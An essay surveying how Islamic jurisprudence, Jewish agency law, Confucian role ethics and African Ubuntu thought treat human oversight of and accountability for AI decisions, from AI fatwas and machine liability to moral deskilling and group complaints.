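In September 2025 a man who often used AI applications to get fatwas asked Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, whether this was allowed. Ayyad answered in Dar al-Ifta's *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for a fatwa, although using AI is permissible in principle. His reason was that no program "so far" matches a human who has a mufti's full training and can adapt a ruling to time, place and circumstance. One of his advisers, Mustafa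 Abdel Karim, took the same position on television in July 2026. Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026) reports that he made a comparison with medicine, saying that nobody should rely on a non-specialist for religion, just as nobody should rely on a non-doctor for the body.

Ayyad does not oppose the technology. A month before the ruling, his office held a conference in Cairo on training muftis for the age of AI, which drew delegations from more than 80 countries, according to Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*. In Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, he wrote about integrating AI into issuing fatwas. This is consistent with the ruling if muftis may use AI but questioners may not use it in place of a mufti.

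However, a ban based on what programs can do "so far" may not hold as they improve. AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that recent models rarely invent citations and do very well on complex reasoning, but still find them prone to misapplying precedents. Their own ban would apply even to a more accurate model. They allow a machine to transmit settled rulings, which even a child could read out from a book, but not to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances. That step needs a person who forms an intention, can be held to the reasoning, and is liable for the result before God and the community.

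AbuTaleb and colleagues take the case for AI fatwas seriously, since there are too few scholars for about 1.9 billion Muslims and, where Muslims are a minority, the alternative to a chatbot may be no guidance at all. But they class easier access as an improvement rather than a necessity, because a late fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith, whereas wrong guidance does. This reasoning is less convincing for an individual. A diabetic who needs to know today whether she may break her fast could be harmed by waiting. Their exception for settled rulings may cover her, but only if someone first decides that her case is ordinary.

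Where Muslim organisations use AI for religious purposes, AbuTaleb and colleagues want committees of scholars and technical experts to evaluate each tool before use, monitor it and approve updates. This oversight requires religious learning, which Article 14 does not.

### The Jewish law of agency

Rabbis have approached AI through *shlichut*, the law of agency, which sets out when one person's act counts as another's. *Chukat 5785* (Nevins, 2025) connects it to AI agents that book flights and may soon act in health care, policing and war. The basic principle is that a person's agent is like the person, so a man can betroth or divorce a woman through an agent.

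An agent's act does not count as the sender's when the act is a sin. If Reuben sends Simon to steal, the court treats Simon as the thief. The Talmud explains that when a master and a pupil give conflicting orders, one obeys the master, so Simon should have obeyed God rather than Reuben. This does not make Reuben innocent. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, wrote that someone who hires a killer escapes execution by the court but is liable to death at the hands of Heaven.

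Someone can acquire a goat through his courtyard, as if the courtyard were his agent, and he can steal one the same way. If there is no agency for sin, it seems that nobody stole the goat. Ravina, a Talmudic sage, answered that this rule applies only when the agent is itself bound by the commandment. Rav Sama answered that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard is not bound by commandments and cannot choose, so its owner is liable under either answer. Abraham's *Agency Matters* uses the same passage to examine agents who are not personally subject to an obligation.

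Scribe Quarterly (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Punishing a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard, because the car is not bound by the law and has no free will. Liability stays with whoever set it to work. Someone who sends a machine to do wrong therefore lacks the defence in court that they might have had if they had sent another adult.

Under Jewish law, a husband also cannot appoint a machine as his agent to deliver a bill of divorce, because an agent must be bound by the law of divorce and a machine is not. Some commandments do not allow even a human agent. For example, nobody can put on tefillin, the small leather boxes worn in prayer, on someone else's behalf.

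Still, being responsible for a machine differs from doing what it does. The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, records a dispute over whether someone may start a process before the Sabbath that finishes on its own during the Sabbath. The school of Hillel allowed this and its view prevailed, which is one reason many observant Jews let a timer switch off the lights on Friday night. They set the timer before the Sabbath and do no forbidden work when the lights go off.

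Rabbis disagree about which older category AI fits. If it resembles an ox, its owner pays according to its record, which in biblical law means half the damage for the first gorings and all of it once the ox is known to be dangerous. Jewish Vues considers comparing AI to a servant instead, which would favour owners because masters did not pay for damage their servants caused. The seventeenth-century rabbi Yehoshua Falk explained that the law of the ox excludes people because of their intelligence. On that reasoning, a sufficiently intelligent AI agent might free its owner from liability. The nineteenth-century rabbi Meir Auerbach disagreed and held that masters had to pay. The comparison is also weak because a servant owed the debt himself and had to pay it once he was free, whereas a software agent cannot later be freed and made to pay.

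The fullest rabbinic ruling is from Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform. Its law committee approved Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) by 18 votes to none. In his own summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins concludes that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. Orthodox Jews do not accept the committee's authority, though they share the Talmudic passages on which the ruling draws.

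### Delegating the task and keeping the duty

The shared argument does not in general require a human in the loop, although its defenders sometimes suggest that it establishes more than it does. If a machine cannot take over a duty, the person who uses it still has the duty, but she may be able to fulfil it by choosing a good system, setting its limits and checking the results. Catholic, Muslim and Jewish writers all accept this for ordinary work, so anticipatory oversight may be enough.

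Accountability can also be a reason to delegate. Nevins credits his colleague Yoni Brafman with the argument that if autonomous systems became more morally consistent than humans, using them might be mandatory. By Nevins's figures, driver error causes about 90 per cent of road deaths in the United States. A transport official who believes she will answer to God for each death must also expect to answer for deaths that a safer machine would have prevented.

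An act cannot be delegated when its nature depends on who performs it. A fatwa without a scholar is only information, and nobody can show mercy on a lender's behalf without the lender's authority. Killing is the most serious case. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and his objection would stand even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers. It is harder to say when a machine begins to "choose", since a soldier who lays a mine also leaves the last step to a device. Diplomats in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons have to draw that line.

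A manager could also accept responsibility in name only, declaring herself responsible for ten thousand automated refusals that she has never looked at. Believers can reply that God will not be deceived, but the people refused need help in this life. AbuTaleb and colleagues therefore ask for liability that courts can enforce, as well as responsibility before God. On these religious views, an overseer who has neither the time nor the power to change anything should decline the post, because accepting a trust one cannot carry out is itself wrong.

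### Persuading people outside the faith

Someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept that God will judge the overseer. AbuTaleb and colleagues anticipate a related challenge, that teachers and culture "program" a human scholar much as data programs a model. They reject the materialism behind this challenge but say their case does not depend on metaphysics. They argue that a ruling needs an accountable author who can explain the reasoning and is personally liable for it.

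A secular reader can accept most of this argument, which is close to the liberal demand for an answerable official. Its point about liability is stronger than its point about explanation. A language model can give reasons that sound as good as a person's, even if they may not match how it reached its answer, but no penalty a court could impose would matter to the model.

Companies complicate even this, because courts fine them although they have no conscience. The Vatican itself wants legal entities to remain accountable for AI. Lawmakers could in principle give an AI system a legal personality and an insurance fund. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a leading international council of Muslim jurists, permits AI under conditions and recommends a study of legal personality for it, so these jurists have not settled the question.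 The insurance fund could compensate a victim but could not regret what happened or resolve to act differently, and many people with no religion would also feel that something was missing.

The Vatican looks for common ground in human rights, which it bases on the dignity of people made in God's image. Non-believers can accept these rights without accepting their religious basis. The encyclical has at least drawn interest from the AI industry. Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas* lists Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who attended the encyclical's presentation, though his attendance doesn't show that he agrees with it.

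Regulators cannot rely on engineers' belief in divine oversight, though it may well restrain sincere believers. AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that the religious view has an advantage because this belief restrains people where the law cannot reach, such as an engineer who knows of a flaw that no auditor will ever find. But a regulator cannot tell which engineers are sincere, and has to write the same inspection rules for all of them.

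## The Confucian case from roles and moral cultivation

Confucians can defend human oversight by starting from relationships, without appealing to a divine judge or to an individual's right to a justification. A doctor owes her patient attention because she is his doctor, and she becomes a better or worse person through the way she gives it. If a machine takes over that work, the patient may lose her attention, and she may lose a way to develop her character.

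The tradition goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose sayings his followers collected in the *Analects*. Its other great classical thinkers, Mencius and Xunzi, disagreed about human nature. Mencius believed people are born with the beginnings of virtue, while Xunzi thought they acquire virtue through long training.

### Humaneness, ritual and roles

The central Confucian virtue is *ren*, which translators render as humaneness or benevolence. Mencius illustrates it with someone who sees a child about to fall into a well and feels alarm at once, without any thought of winning praise.

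*Li*, or ritual propriety, covers conduct ranging from sacrifices and receiving guests to clothing and posture. Pak-Hang Wong's *Rituals and Machines* (2019), which applies the idea to robots, explains that *li* gives much more detailed guidance than a general principle. A daughter may learn from a principle that she should care for her elderly father because he has dignity, or because care does good. She also learns from *li* how people in her community care for a parent, including the right manner and expression. Xunzi thought that ritual also trains the feelings, since it "subtracts from what is excessive and adds to what is insufficient".

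Confucius considered ritual worthless without humaneness, asking in the *Analects*, "What can a man do with the rites who is not benevolent?" He also accepted changes to the rites when he saw a good reason. He wore the new silk ceremonial cap instead of the prescribed linen one because it was more frugal, but he kept bowing before he climbed the steps, even though most people now bowed at the top, which he found too casual. Joseph Chan (2002), in *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism*, takes this as evidence that Confucius examined the reason behind a rite and did not simply follow the majority.

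Classical texts describe five model relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. According to Wong, whether someone is fully a person depends on how well they fulfil their roles and relationships. The philosopher Roger Ames goes further and identifies a person with the roles she lives. On his view, a woman who is a daughter, doctor and neighbour has no separate self that could remain good while she neglected all three roles. This does not mean that people who fail in their roles lose their claim to care, since the child at the well is a stranger who has done nothing to earn a rescue.

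### Duties that stay with the role

Confucius complained that people in his day thought it enough to feed their parents, although they fed their dogs and horses too. He asked what the difference was if they showed no respect. He also said that if he did not take part in a sacrifice, it was as if he had not sacrificed. A son who buys his mother a care robot and stops visiting has made the mistake Confucius described, even if the robot does every task well, because it cannot fulfil his role as her son.

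The same reasoning applies to doctors, teachers and magistrates whose roles include judging the case in front of them. By this reasoning, the overseer should already have a relationship with the affected person, so a patient's own doctor is a better choice than a technician watching a dashboard. This standard for choosing an overseer is more definite than the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

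Confucians can still delegate a great deal. Wong builds on the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's three rules for robots. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role. When it has another option, it must not do to people what they would most dislike. It must also help people who are trying to improve morally, and refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them. Wong adds that *li* should determine which roles robots may have. For example, a care robot might lift patients but leave comforting them to nurses and relatives.

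The argument is weaker where people have no prior relationship. *Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles* (2025) extends Confucian role ethics to cars and holds that algorithms, however sophisticated, can never replace a human moral agent. It would allow driverless vehicles only on closed roads built for them. On all other roads, a responsible person would have to keep control of the vehicle and handle emergencies.

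This rule is strict, since companies already run driverless taxis on ordinary streets in China and the United States. Treating closed and open roads differently makes sense, because a closed road has no pedestrians to whom a driver would owe care. But human control on open roads may achieve little in an emergency, especially if the person seldom drives. A Confucian transport minister, like a religious one, would also have to answer for deaths that a safer machine could have prevented, and a motorist's relationship with passing strangers does not seem a strong enough reason to accept those deaths.

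### Judgement as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral abilities when technology removes the occasions to practise them. Learning to comfort a frightened patient takes experience and feedback, much as learning chess does. If robots do the comforting, experienced nurses get worse at it and new ones never learn.

Wong accepts this and asks how people acquire virtue. If they acquire it as a by-product of trying to do a job well, they have no reason to keep practising once robots do the job better. If they instead cultivate it deliberately, as a skill, deskilling is bad because it hinders their moral growth, and no amount of efficiency makes up for that. Wong thinks this second account explains the harm well but puts too much blame on individuals, as if every user were free to choose better technology. In his Confucian account, the loss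 is shared. When a community neglects its rituals of care, its members also lose their sense of what caring for someone means.

Wong writes about care robots, but his argument also applies to people who supervise AI. Suppose a benefits system gets 99 per cent of its decisions right, and caseworkers spend ten years approving them. Claimants may be better off, but the caseworkers have had little practice in telling a dishonest claimant from a frightened one who contradicts herself. For a Confucian, this lack of practice would be a moral harm even if the system made no mistakes. It is also dangerous, because the caseworkers need that skill to find the 1 per cent of decisions that are wrong.

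There is little evidence on how fast moral judgement decays. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most research on moral deskilling is conceptual or narrative. Delegation might even help, by giving people more time for difficult cases. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who reflect on their own character could gain skills of judgement as they lose technical ones. But it finds no sure remedy when people always hand the same task to a machine. Part of the problem is that they often have good reason to, because it frees their judgement for other things.

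Another objection is that if caseworkers are less accurate than the system, letting them decide cases for their own development would harm some claimants. It would be better for caseworkers to judge a sample of cases before they see the system's answers, and for a colleague to examine the disagreements. This would keep caseworkers in practice without making claimants depend on rusty skills. Confucians have a precedent for this kind of rehearsal in ritual. Wong cites Michael Puett, a historian of China, who argues that ritual creates an "as if" space where people can train their responses.

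Wong also admits a weakness in his proposal. Rituals tend to be conservative, and technology may change a practice so radically that the old rituals no longer apply. He replies that communities have updated their rituals before, and that such a change would also be a problem for other moral standards, but he does not consider these answers satisfactory.

### The duty to remonstrate

In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether obeying his father's orders makes someone a good son. Confucius rejects the idea and says that an emperor with seven ministers willing to tell him he was wrong would keep his throne even if he governed badly (*Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, Chinese Text Project translation). A prince needed five such ministers, and a great officer needed three. In his version of the conversation, Xunzi adds that obedience alone does not make a minister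 loyal (*Way of the Son*, Chinese Text Project). The minister must examine why he obeys and follow the Way, the right course of conduct, rather than the ruler.

A minister could lose his life for this. *Remonstrance*, an essay on China's scholar-officials, quotes Confucius approving of the scholar who, "perceiving danger, is prepared to sacrifice his life". Chan imagines an official whose emperor treats even resignation as a protest, so the official must either help with immoral policies or speak out and die. The ruler had duties too, and Confucius told a duke to employ his ministers according to ritual.

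A Confucian would give overseers a duty to speak up as well as the powers that Article 14 describes. An overseer who noticed an injustice and kept quiet would have failed in her role. She would also have to do more than reverse individual wrongful refusals. The classical minister corrected the person in charge, so an overseer would have to tell the head of the agency if the whole system was unfair.

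Few overseers have the rank to do that. They would need direct access to whoever chose the system, and protection from dismissal. Having several overseers would also help, since a director can ignore one critic more easily than seven. Imperial governments partly provided for this with the Censorate, an office whose members criticised policy and impeached other officials. Courage still matters, but a safeguard will usually fail if it works only when a junior employee is willing to lose her job.

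### Robots that rebuke people

Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and their colleagues reverse the direction of remonstrance, so that the machine remonstrates with the person. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) proposed a Confucian robot ethics based on roles, as an alternative to programming robots with rules or calculations of benefit. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) then argued that a robot should sometimes rebuke people who ask it to do wrong.

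Their argument draws on their own experiments. Participants imagined or watched someone telling a robot to destroy a computer in a room with two. The robot asked only which one the person meant. Afterwards participants were more inclined to think destroying the computer was permissible, apparently because the robot's question implied that it was.

Zhu and colleagues compare the robot to a good friend, who in Confucian ethics should tell you when you are going wrong. They recommend that the robot object before the person acts, and only if the objection is likely to help. In a hospital, for example, a system might object when a manager tells it to rank patients by ability to pay. The manager would still make the decision, but only after hearing the objection.

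There is little evidence that this improves anyone. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, compared robots that appealed to people's roles with robots that appealed to general norms. Their results suggest that role-based language may work better when people also do exercises in reflection. *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* (2023) cites experiments with educational technology that imply a different, and possibly opposing, account of how shame affects personal development. People may also rely on the robot instead of their own conscience. Zhu and colleagues want users eventually to question their own conduct without prompting. If users never did, the robot would be causing the deskilling that worries Wong.

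Confucians also disagree about whether a machine could fill a role properly. The *Analects* states that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a tool with one limited use. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, reports that many scholars therefore consider Confucian AI a contradiction in terms, since a program has no character and no real relationships. Seok thinks that developers could nevertheless train AI systems to recognise and act on the duties of particular roles. If he is right, the claim that only humans can hold these roles becomes harder to defend. A machine could not be someone's son, but it might become something like a colleague or an adviser. This possibility is harder for Confucians to rule out than for Catholics, who tie moral agency to a conscience that they believe machines can never have.

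### Self-determination and family-determination

When oversight depends on the affected person's agreement, someone must decide whose agreement counts. Ruiping Fan's *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) argues that Western and East Asian medical ethics give incompatible answers. The Western principle of autonomy calls for self-determination, treats what is good for a person as subjective, and values independence, while the East Asian principle calls for family-determination, treats the good as objective, and values "harmonious dependence". Fan argues that the two differ even at the most general level, so they are not versions of one idea.

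On Fan's view, an AI system that recommends a treatment would need the family's agreement, and relatives could be right about what is good for a patient even if she preferred something else. *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress’ Principle of Respect* defends the Western principle of respect for autonomy, as set out in Beauchamp and Childress's standard bioethics textbook. It argues that the principle is compatible with family decisions once one spells out what it requires in a particular setting. This is convincing when a patient wants her family to decide. But respect for autonomy conflicts with Fan's view when she is competent and objects, or when she wants to take back a decision she had left to her relatives.

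Chan gives a different account of Confucian autonomy. He was answering intellectuals of China's May Fourth Movement, such as Chen Duxiu, who accused Confucianism in the early twentieth century of crushing the individual. His argument also bears on Fan's. He finds two elements of moral autonomy in the classics. People must embrace morality willingly, and they must reflect on what it requires. Confucius said that "even a common man cannot be deprived of his will", and he despised the respectable villager who behaves well only to please others. Confucians locate morality in human nature or Heaven, so Chan does not find in the classics Kant's idea that reason gives itself the moral law. Confucians also do not think people can choose their own values.

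Scholars disagree about how much weight to put on reflection. Chi-keung Chan (2026), in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, defends the central insight of the philosopher Herbert Fingarette, who based Confucian ethics mainly on shared ritual rather than inward deliberation.

Joseph Chan distinguishes moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which means shaping one's own life by choosing among worthwhile options. Children who accepted an arranged marriage because they believed in filial piety kept their moral autonomy but had little personal autonomy. In human oversight, the classical idea of moral autonomy therefore protects the overseer better than the affected person. It supports an official who refuses to sign what she believes is wrong, but gives little help to a patient who simply wants a different treatment from the one her family prefers.

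Chan therefore wants modern Confucians to add personal autonomy to their ethics, as a value that others can sometimes outweigh. Parents today often know too little about their children's careers and circumstances to decide for them, so a loving father should help his children choose. Children can show respect by asking for his advice. On this view, relatives would advise a competent patient about an AI system's recommendation, and she would normally decide.

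### Deference and exclusion

Critics since Chen Duxiu have argued that filial piety teaches people to obey anyone in authority. If so, employees in a Confucian workplace would be unlikely to overrule an AI system that their director favors. Confucians usually reply by citing remonstrance. Sarkissian (2023), in *How Remonstration Fails*, finds this reply unconvincing. According to one ritual text, a son should correct his parents gently and stay respectful even if they beat him until he bleeds. According to another, if they will not listen, he should go along with them as though the idea had been his own. Xunzi offers the firmest support for disobedience, but he had less influence on later Confucians.

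Sarkissian mostly discusses parents, however, and one of the texts he cites treats ministers differently. In that text, a son should conceal his father's faults, but a minister should stand up to his ruler and not cover up the ruler's wrongdoing. An employee who oversees an AI system is much closer to a minister than to a son. The tradition therefore contains a basis for independent oversight, although an employer could quote other passages against it. A rule that relied on remonstrance would have to state plainly that overseers may refuse, because the classics do not settle the matter.

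The affected person can also complain of not being heard. In the classical stories, ministers speak on behalf of the people, who rarely speak for themselves. Family-determination can similarly silence a patient. *對自主的再思考*, a Taiwanese essay on relational autonomy, values including the family but warns that too much deference to patriarchal authority could put harmful pressure on patients. Its author sits on a hospital ethics committee that reviews transplants from living donors and checks that each donor can decide rationally and is not under obvious pressure from others.

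Chan admits that classical Confucians expected moral autonomy mainly of an elite, but argues that they also believed everyone is born with an equal capacity to become moral, and that most people in Confucius's day had no time or money for study. Mass education has largely removed that reason for leaving judgement to the few. This supports giving patients and claimants a voice of their own. An overseer would need to speak to the affected person alone at least once, since a patient who disagrees with her father may not say so in front of him.

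### The charge of Legalism

The Legalists, ancient rivals of the Confucians, wanted rulers to control people through strict laws, rewards and punishments. Dellios and Ferguson (2024), in *The Confucian Counsellor*, argue that AI "with Legalist characteristics" is gaining ground as a way to "harmonize" and control society, citing China's surveillance technologies as an example. Harmony is a Confucian ideal, so this language can make coercion look like moral education. For instance, a government might describe a system that tracks and penalises citizens as a way to cultivate trust, and its officials' unlimited power over that system as human oversight.

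The *Analects* contains a strong reply in Confucius's warning that people ruled by edicts and punishments "will stay out of trouble but will have no sense of shame". He wanted rulers to lead by virtue and ritual, so that people would reform themselves. Someone who behaves well only because they are on camera resembles his respectable villager, even if surveillance makes the streets more orderly.

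But Confucians cannot blame all coercion on the Legalists. Xunzi wrote that a gentleman has to argue against evil doctrines because he lacks the power to suppress them by punishment, which suggests he would if he could. Xunzi is also traditionally said to have taught Han Fei, the best-known Legalist. Chan concludes that Confucian moral autonomy rules out an oppressive society but could allow milder restrictions, such as a ban on an especially dangerous book. His proposal to add personal autonomy would protect people more firmly, but he would still let the state restrict some choices for moral reasons.

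Dellios and Ferguson propose a virtual Confucian counsellor to advise governments, and hope it would prevent authoritarians from capturing AI. It seems unlikely to do this alone, because whoever controls the counsellor could train it to agree with them. Human ministers would also have to be free to criticise both the ruler and the counsellor. Quotations from Confucius cannot show whether Chinese law gives officials this freedom.

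## African accounts of personhood through community

African arguments about AI often start from membership of a community, more so than Confucian ethics, which starts from particular roles such as doctor or daughter. The best-known term in these arguments is *Ubuntu*, which means something like "humanity" or "humaneness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. In *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, Akpah connects it with the Nguni proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other people". The proverb means that people become fully human through their relationships with others, not that a hermit isn't a human being.

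Feminist philosophers of relational autonomy ask how people come to govern themselves, while African philosophers have debated the more basic question of what makes someone a person.

### Menkiti and Gyekye on becoming a person

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that, in African thought, the community makes someone a person. He built on a line by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". According to Menkiti, people acquire personhood gradually by meeting their obligations, and they can fail to acquire it. In *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*, Horsthemke (2018) describes personhood in Menkiti's account as growing with moral maturity, seniority and agency. Menkiti pointed out that English and many other languages call a baby "it", and that African communities hold elaborate funerals for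 old people but mourn children with little ritual.

In *Person and community in African thought*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002) rejects both pieces of Menkiti's evidence. The Akan language of Ghana has a single pronoun for babies, adults and dogs, so by Menkiti's reasoning even the oldest man in the village might not be a person. Akan parents have other reasons to restrain their grief for a dead child. Some believe too much mourning could make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be reborn.

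Akan speakers say of a cruel or selfish man that he "is not a person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* gives an example of the opposite judgement: Zambia's former president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". Gyekye takes such remarks as judgements of character. In his view, people expect kindness from a cruel man, but not from a colt, because the man is a person and capable of it. He can lose his neighbours' respect without becoming less of a person.

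Gyekye finds a basis for inborn worth in the Akan maxim that all persons are children of God and no one is a child of the earth, though he thinks reflection on human nature can lead to the same conclusion. A community nurtures people's reason and moral sense but does not create them. In what he calls moderate communitarianism, relationships partly make people who they are, and individuals have rights, but duties come first. Many duties don't depend on rights. For example, someone who helps a stranger in distress usually responds to the stranger's plight without first considering whether the stranger is entitled to help.

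The dispute matters for oversight because people often need to complain when their reputation has suffered. If an AI system wrongly flags a young woman for benefit fraud, her neighbours may think badly of her, and a community that followed Menkiti might give her word less weight than an elder's. Menkiti could reply that her interests count whether or not she has achieved full personhood. But Gyekye's view gives her a right to be heard that does not depend on her reputation, so it is a safer basis for an oversight rule.

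### Metz on harmony

In *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2024) draws on African thought to build a general theory of dignity and rights. On his account, acting rightly means honouring people's capacity for harmonious, or friendly, relationships. In such relationships, people share a way of life, feeling that they belong together and helping one another reach their goals. They also care for one another's quality of life, meeting each other's needs out of sympathy. A benefits office that paid everyone correctly but encouraged neighbours to inform on each other would meet people's needs while damaging their sense of belonging.

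Metz bases dignity on the capacity for communal relationships, so a migrant with no friends and no clan has as much dignity as anyone. He holds that a human rights violation seriously degrades this capacity, often by treating someone as an enemy. His examples include kidnapping for ransom, restricting where people may live because of their race, and punishing political speech to prevent a vote. Wealthy states also violate rights when they fail to provide food, shelter or health care that they could easily afford.

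Kantians base dignity on the ability to choose for oneself. Metz thinks people also have dignity partly because they can receive help and friendship. An appeals procedure mainly serves people who can argue their own case. In his view, an agency would also owe something to a claimant who never appeals because she cannot read the letter, and an overseer should look for people like her. Someone with advanced dementia is a harder case for his theory, because she can still receive care but may never again be able to give it.

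### From relational personhood to AI governance

The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises a paper in which Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decision systems violate Ubuntu's relational personhood. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi traces how Western thinkers came to treat rationality as the mark of a person, and wants to put relationships in its place. Predictive policing, for example, reduces a resident to data points and treats him as separate from his community, which weakens both. Mhlambi also compares companies that gather data in the name of computing with colonisers who justified their demands in the name of progress.

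In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) apply this criticism to the principle of autonomy. They argue that existing AI ethics frameworks understand autonomy only as rational self-determination, and so overlook many ways of violating it, as well as wider harms rooted in colonisation. They would keep the principle but rethink it in relational terms, using moral philosophy and Ubuntu.

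These accounts give a reason to doubt the usual form of oversight, in which one official reviews one file. If relationships partly make people who they are, damaging those relationships harms the people in them. An AI system can cause such damage through thousands of decisions that each look defensible. A reviewer who opens one file can check whether the decision fits the facts in it, but will miss harm to a relationship or harm that shows up only across a group.

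Suppose a lending app refuses a woman a loan because it lowers borrowers' scores when people in their phone contacts miss repayments. A reviewer confirms that two of the woman's cousins are behind on their loans and that borrowers with such contacts default more often, so the reviewer upholds the refusal. People across the town are deleting the numbers of relatives in debt and refusing to be seen with them, but none of the loan files show this.

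The borrower's consent does not solve this problem either, because she cannot consent for her cousins. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues more generally that data about one person affects others and becomes valuable when companies combine it to find patterns. It suggests understanding privacy as "relational integrity", which depends on collective responsibility and oversight rather than on individual permissions.

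A liberal regulator could find some of these harms without drawing on Ubuntu, by comparing refusal rates between neighbourhoods. But refusal rates would not show that cousins had stopped speaking, and the regulator might not think to look for that. Officials also still need to review individual files. When a background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, she needed an official to look at her own case. A meeting about housing policy might never have found the mistake.

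### Group complaints, consensus and repair

Afrika Techno Policy argues that writers on Ubuntu and AI often praise solidarity and care without showing how these would change institutions. Some changes seem to follow from these writers' premises. The first would let a group complain about a system even if none of its members can show a mistake in their own case. In the lending example, a savings club or a residents' association could ask the regulator to examine the use of contact data, and could see figures for the whole town.

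African human rights law has a precedent for complaints made on a community's behalf. In 2001, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled on a complaint from two campaign groups about oil pollution in Ogoniland, Nigeria. The groups did not have to be victims themselves, and the Commission found that the government had violated the Ogoni people's rights. A similar rule for AI would need some check that complainants spoke for the people they claimed to represent, and it should leave each member of the community free to complain alone.

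Ubuntu would also change how people deliberate about AI. Akpah associates it with community forums and public hearings that aim for an agreement everyone can accept, with leaders acting as trustees of the community. If a town uses AI to assign school places, a majority vote would let forty parents outvote a family whose child faces a two-hour journey. If they needed consensus, they would have to keep talking until that family could accept the plan, perhaps because the town had added a bus.

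Akpah also says that Ubuntu favours restoring relationships over punishing offenders. Wright reports a related idea from Mhlambi, that people who harm the community can lose their personhood and later regain it. A remedy should therefore give wrongdoers a way back. The lending company might refund its charges and stop using contact data, but a refund would not end the family quarrels the company had caused. It could also explain publicly that its own design had lowered people's scores, so that borrowers stopped blaming their cousins.

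A rich company might prefer an apology to a fine, and its victims might feel obliged to forgive. Repair should therefore come on top of compensation and legal penalties. South Africa's reconciliation after apartheid, the usual example of success, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Akpah credits Ubuntu with a part in it, as Archbishop Desmond Tutu did, but Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, cites research by Christian Gade which found that Ubuntu had no significant role in the country's truth and reconciliation process, and that the commission in charge made no conscious attempt to use it.

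In medicine, an Ubuntu approach would require the overseer to assess more than accuracy. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 article on clinical AI in Africa, argues that an accurate recommendation may still be ethically inadequate if it ignores a patient's family obligations, religious commitments or ability to follow the treatment. The overseer would have to talk to the patient to learn these details, because the system may never receive them.

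### UNESCO's early principles and recent African policy

COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, proposed principles for AI ethics before UNESCO drafted its recommendation on the subject. Van Norren (2022) compares these principles with Ubuntu in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*. COMEST started from individual human rights, sustainability and good governance as universal concepts. Van Norren finds these not fully compatible with Ubuntu, in which people are also related to past and future generations. She adds that Ubuntu favours sharing the benefits of AI over competing for them, and consensus over representative democracy.

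Van Norren's findings on privacy are the most awkward for a regulator. According to her, Ubuntu calls for openness towards members of one's group rather than individual privacy, and for stronger protection of the group's privacy. Protecting group privacy could help a village that does not want a foreign company to mine its health records. But openness within the group could expose a woman who is hiding a diagnosis from her husband's family, and an overseer would need a rule that protected her as well.

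Van Norren also expects AI in elder care to be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because caring for elders builds moral personhood. Her worry resembles the Confucian one about care robots, but she thinks AI could be useful if it helped families provide care at home. She also wants UNESCO to change how it consults, because many African experts studied in Westernised education systems, and asking them does not guarantee that African philosophers or sages will be heard.

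African institutions have done little to turn these ideas into rules. In April 2025, the African Commission published a draft study on AI for public comment. It urges states to consider the morals and traditional values of the communities that AI affects, and names Ubuntu as a framework that contains such values. Yilma objects that the study barely explores Ubuntu and leaves it to states and "African stakeholders" to work out which values to build into AI. The phrase "African stakeholders" might not cover the foreign companies that supply many of the systems. Yilma also finds that the African Union's 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu only in passing.

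Other recent work is still at the stage of argument. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, considers what happens to relational personhood when people spend much of their day talking to chatbots that imitate human company without sharing in it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* warns that many imported governance models assume strong regulators and a domestic AI industry. A consensus rule would have the same problem, because a town has little to bargain with if the developer is abroad and can refuse to attend.

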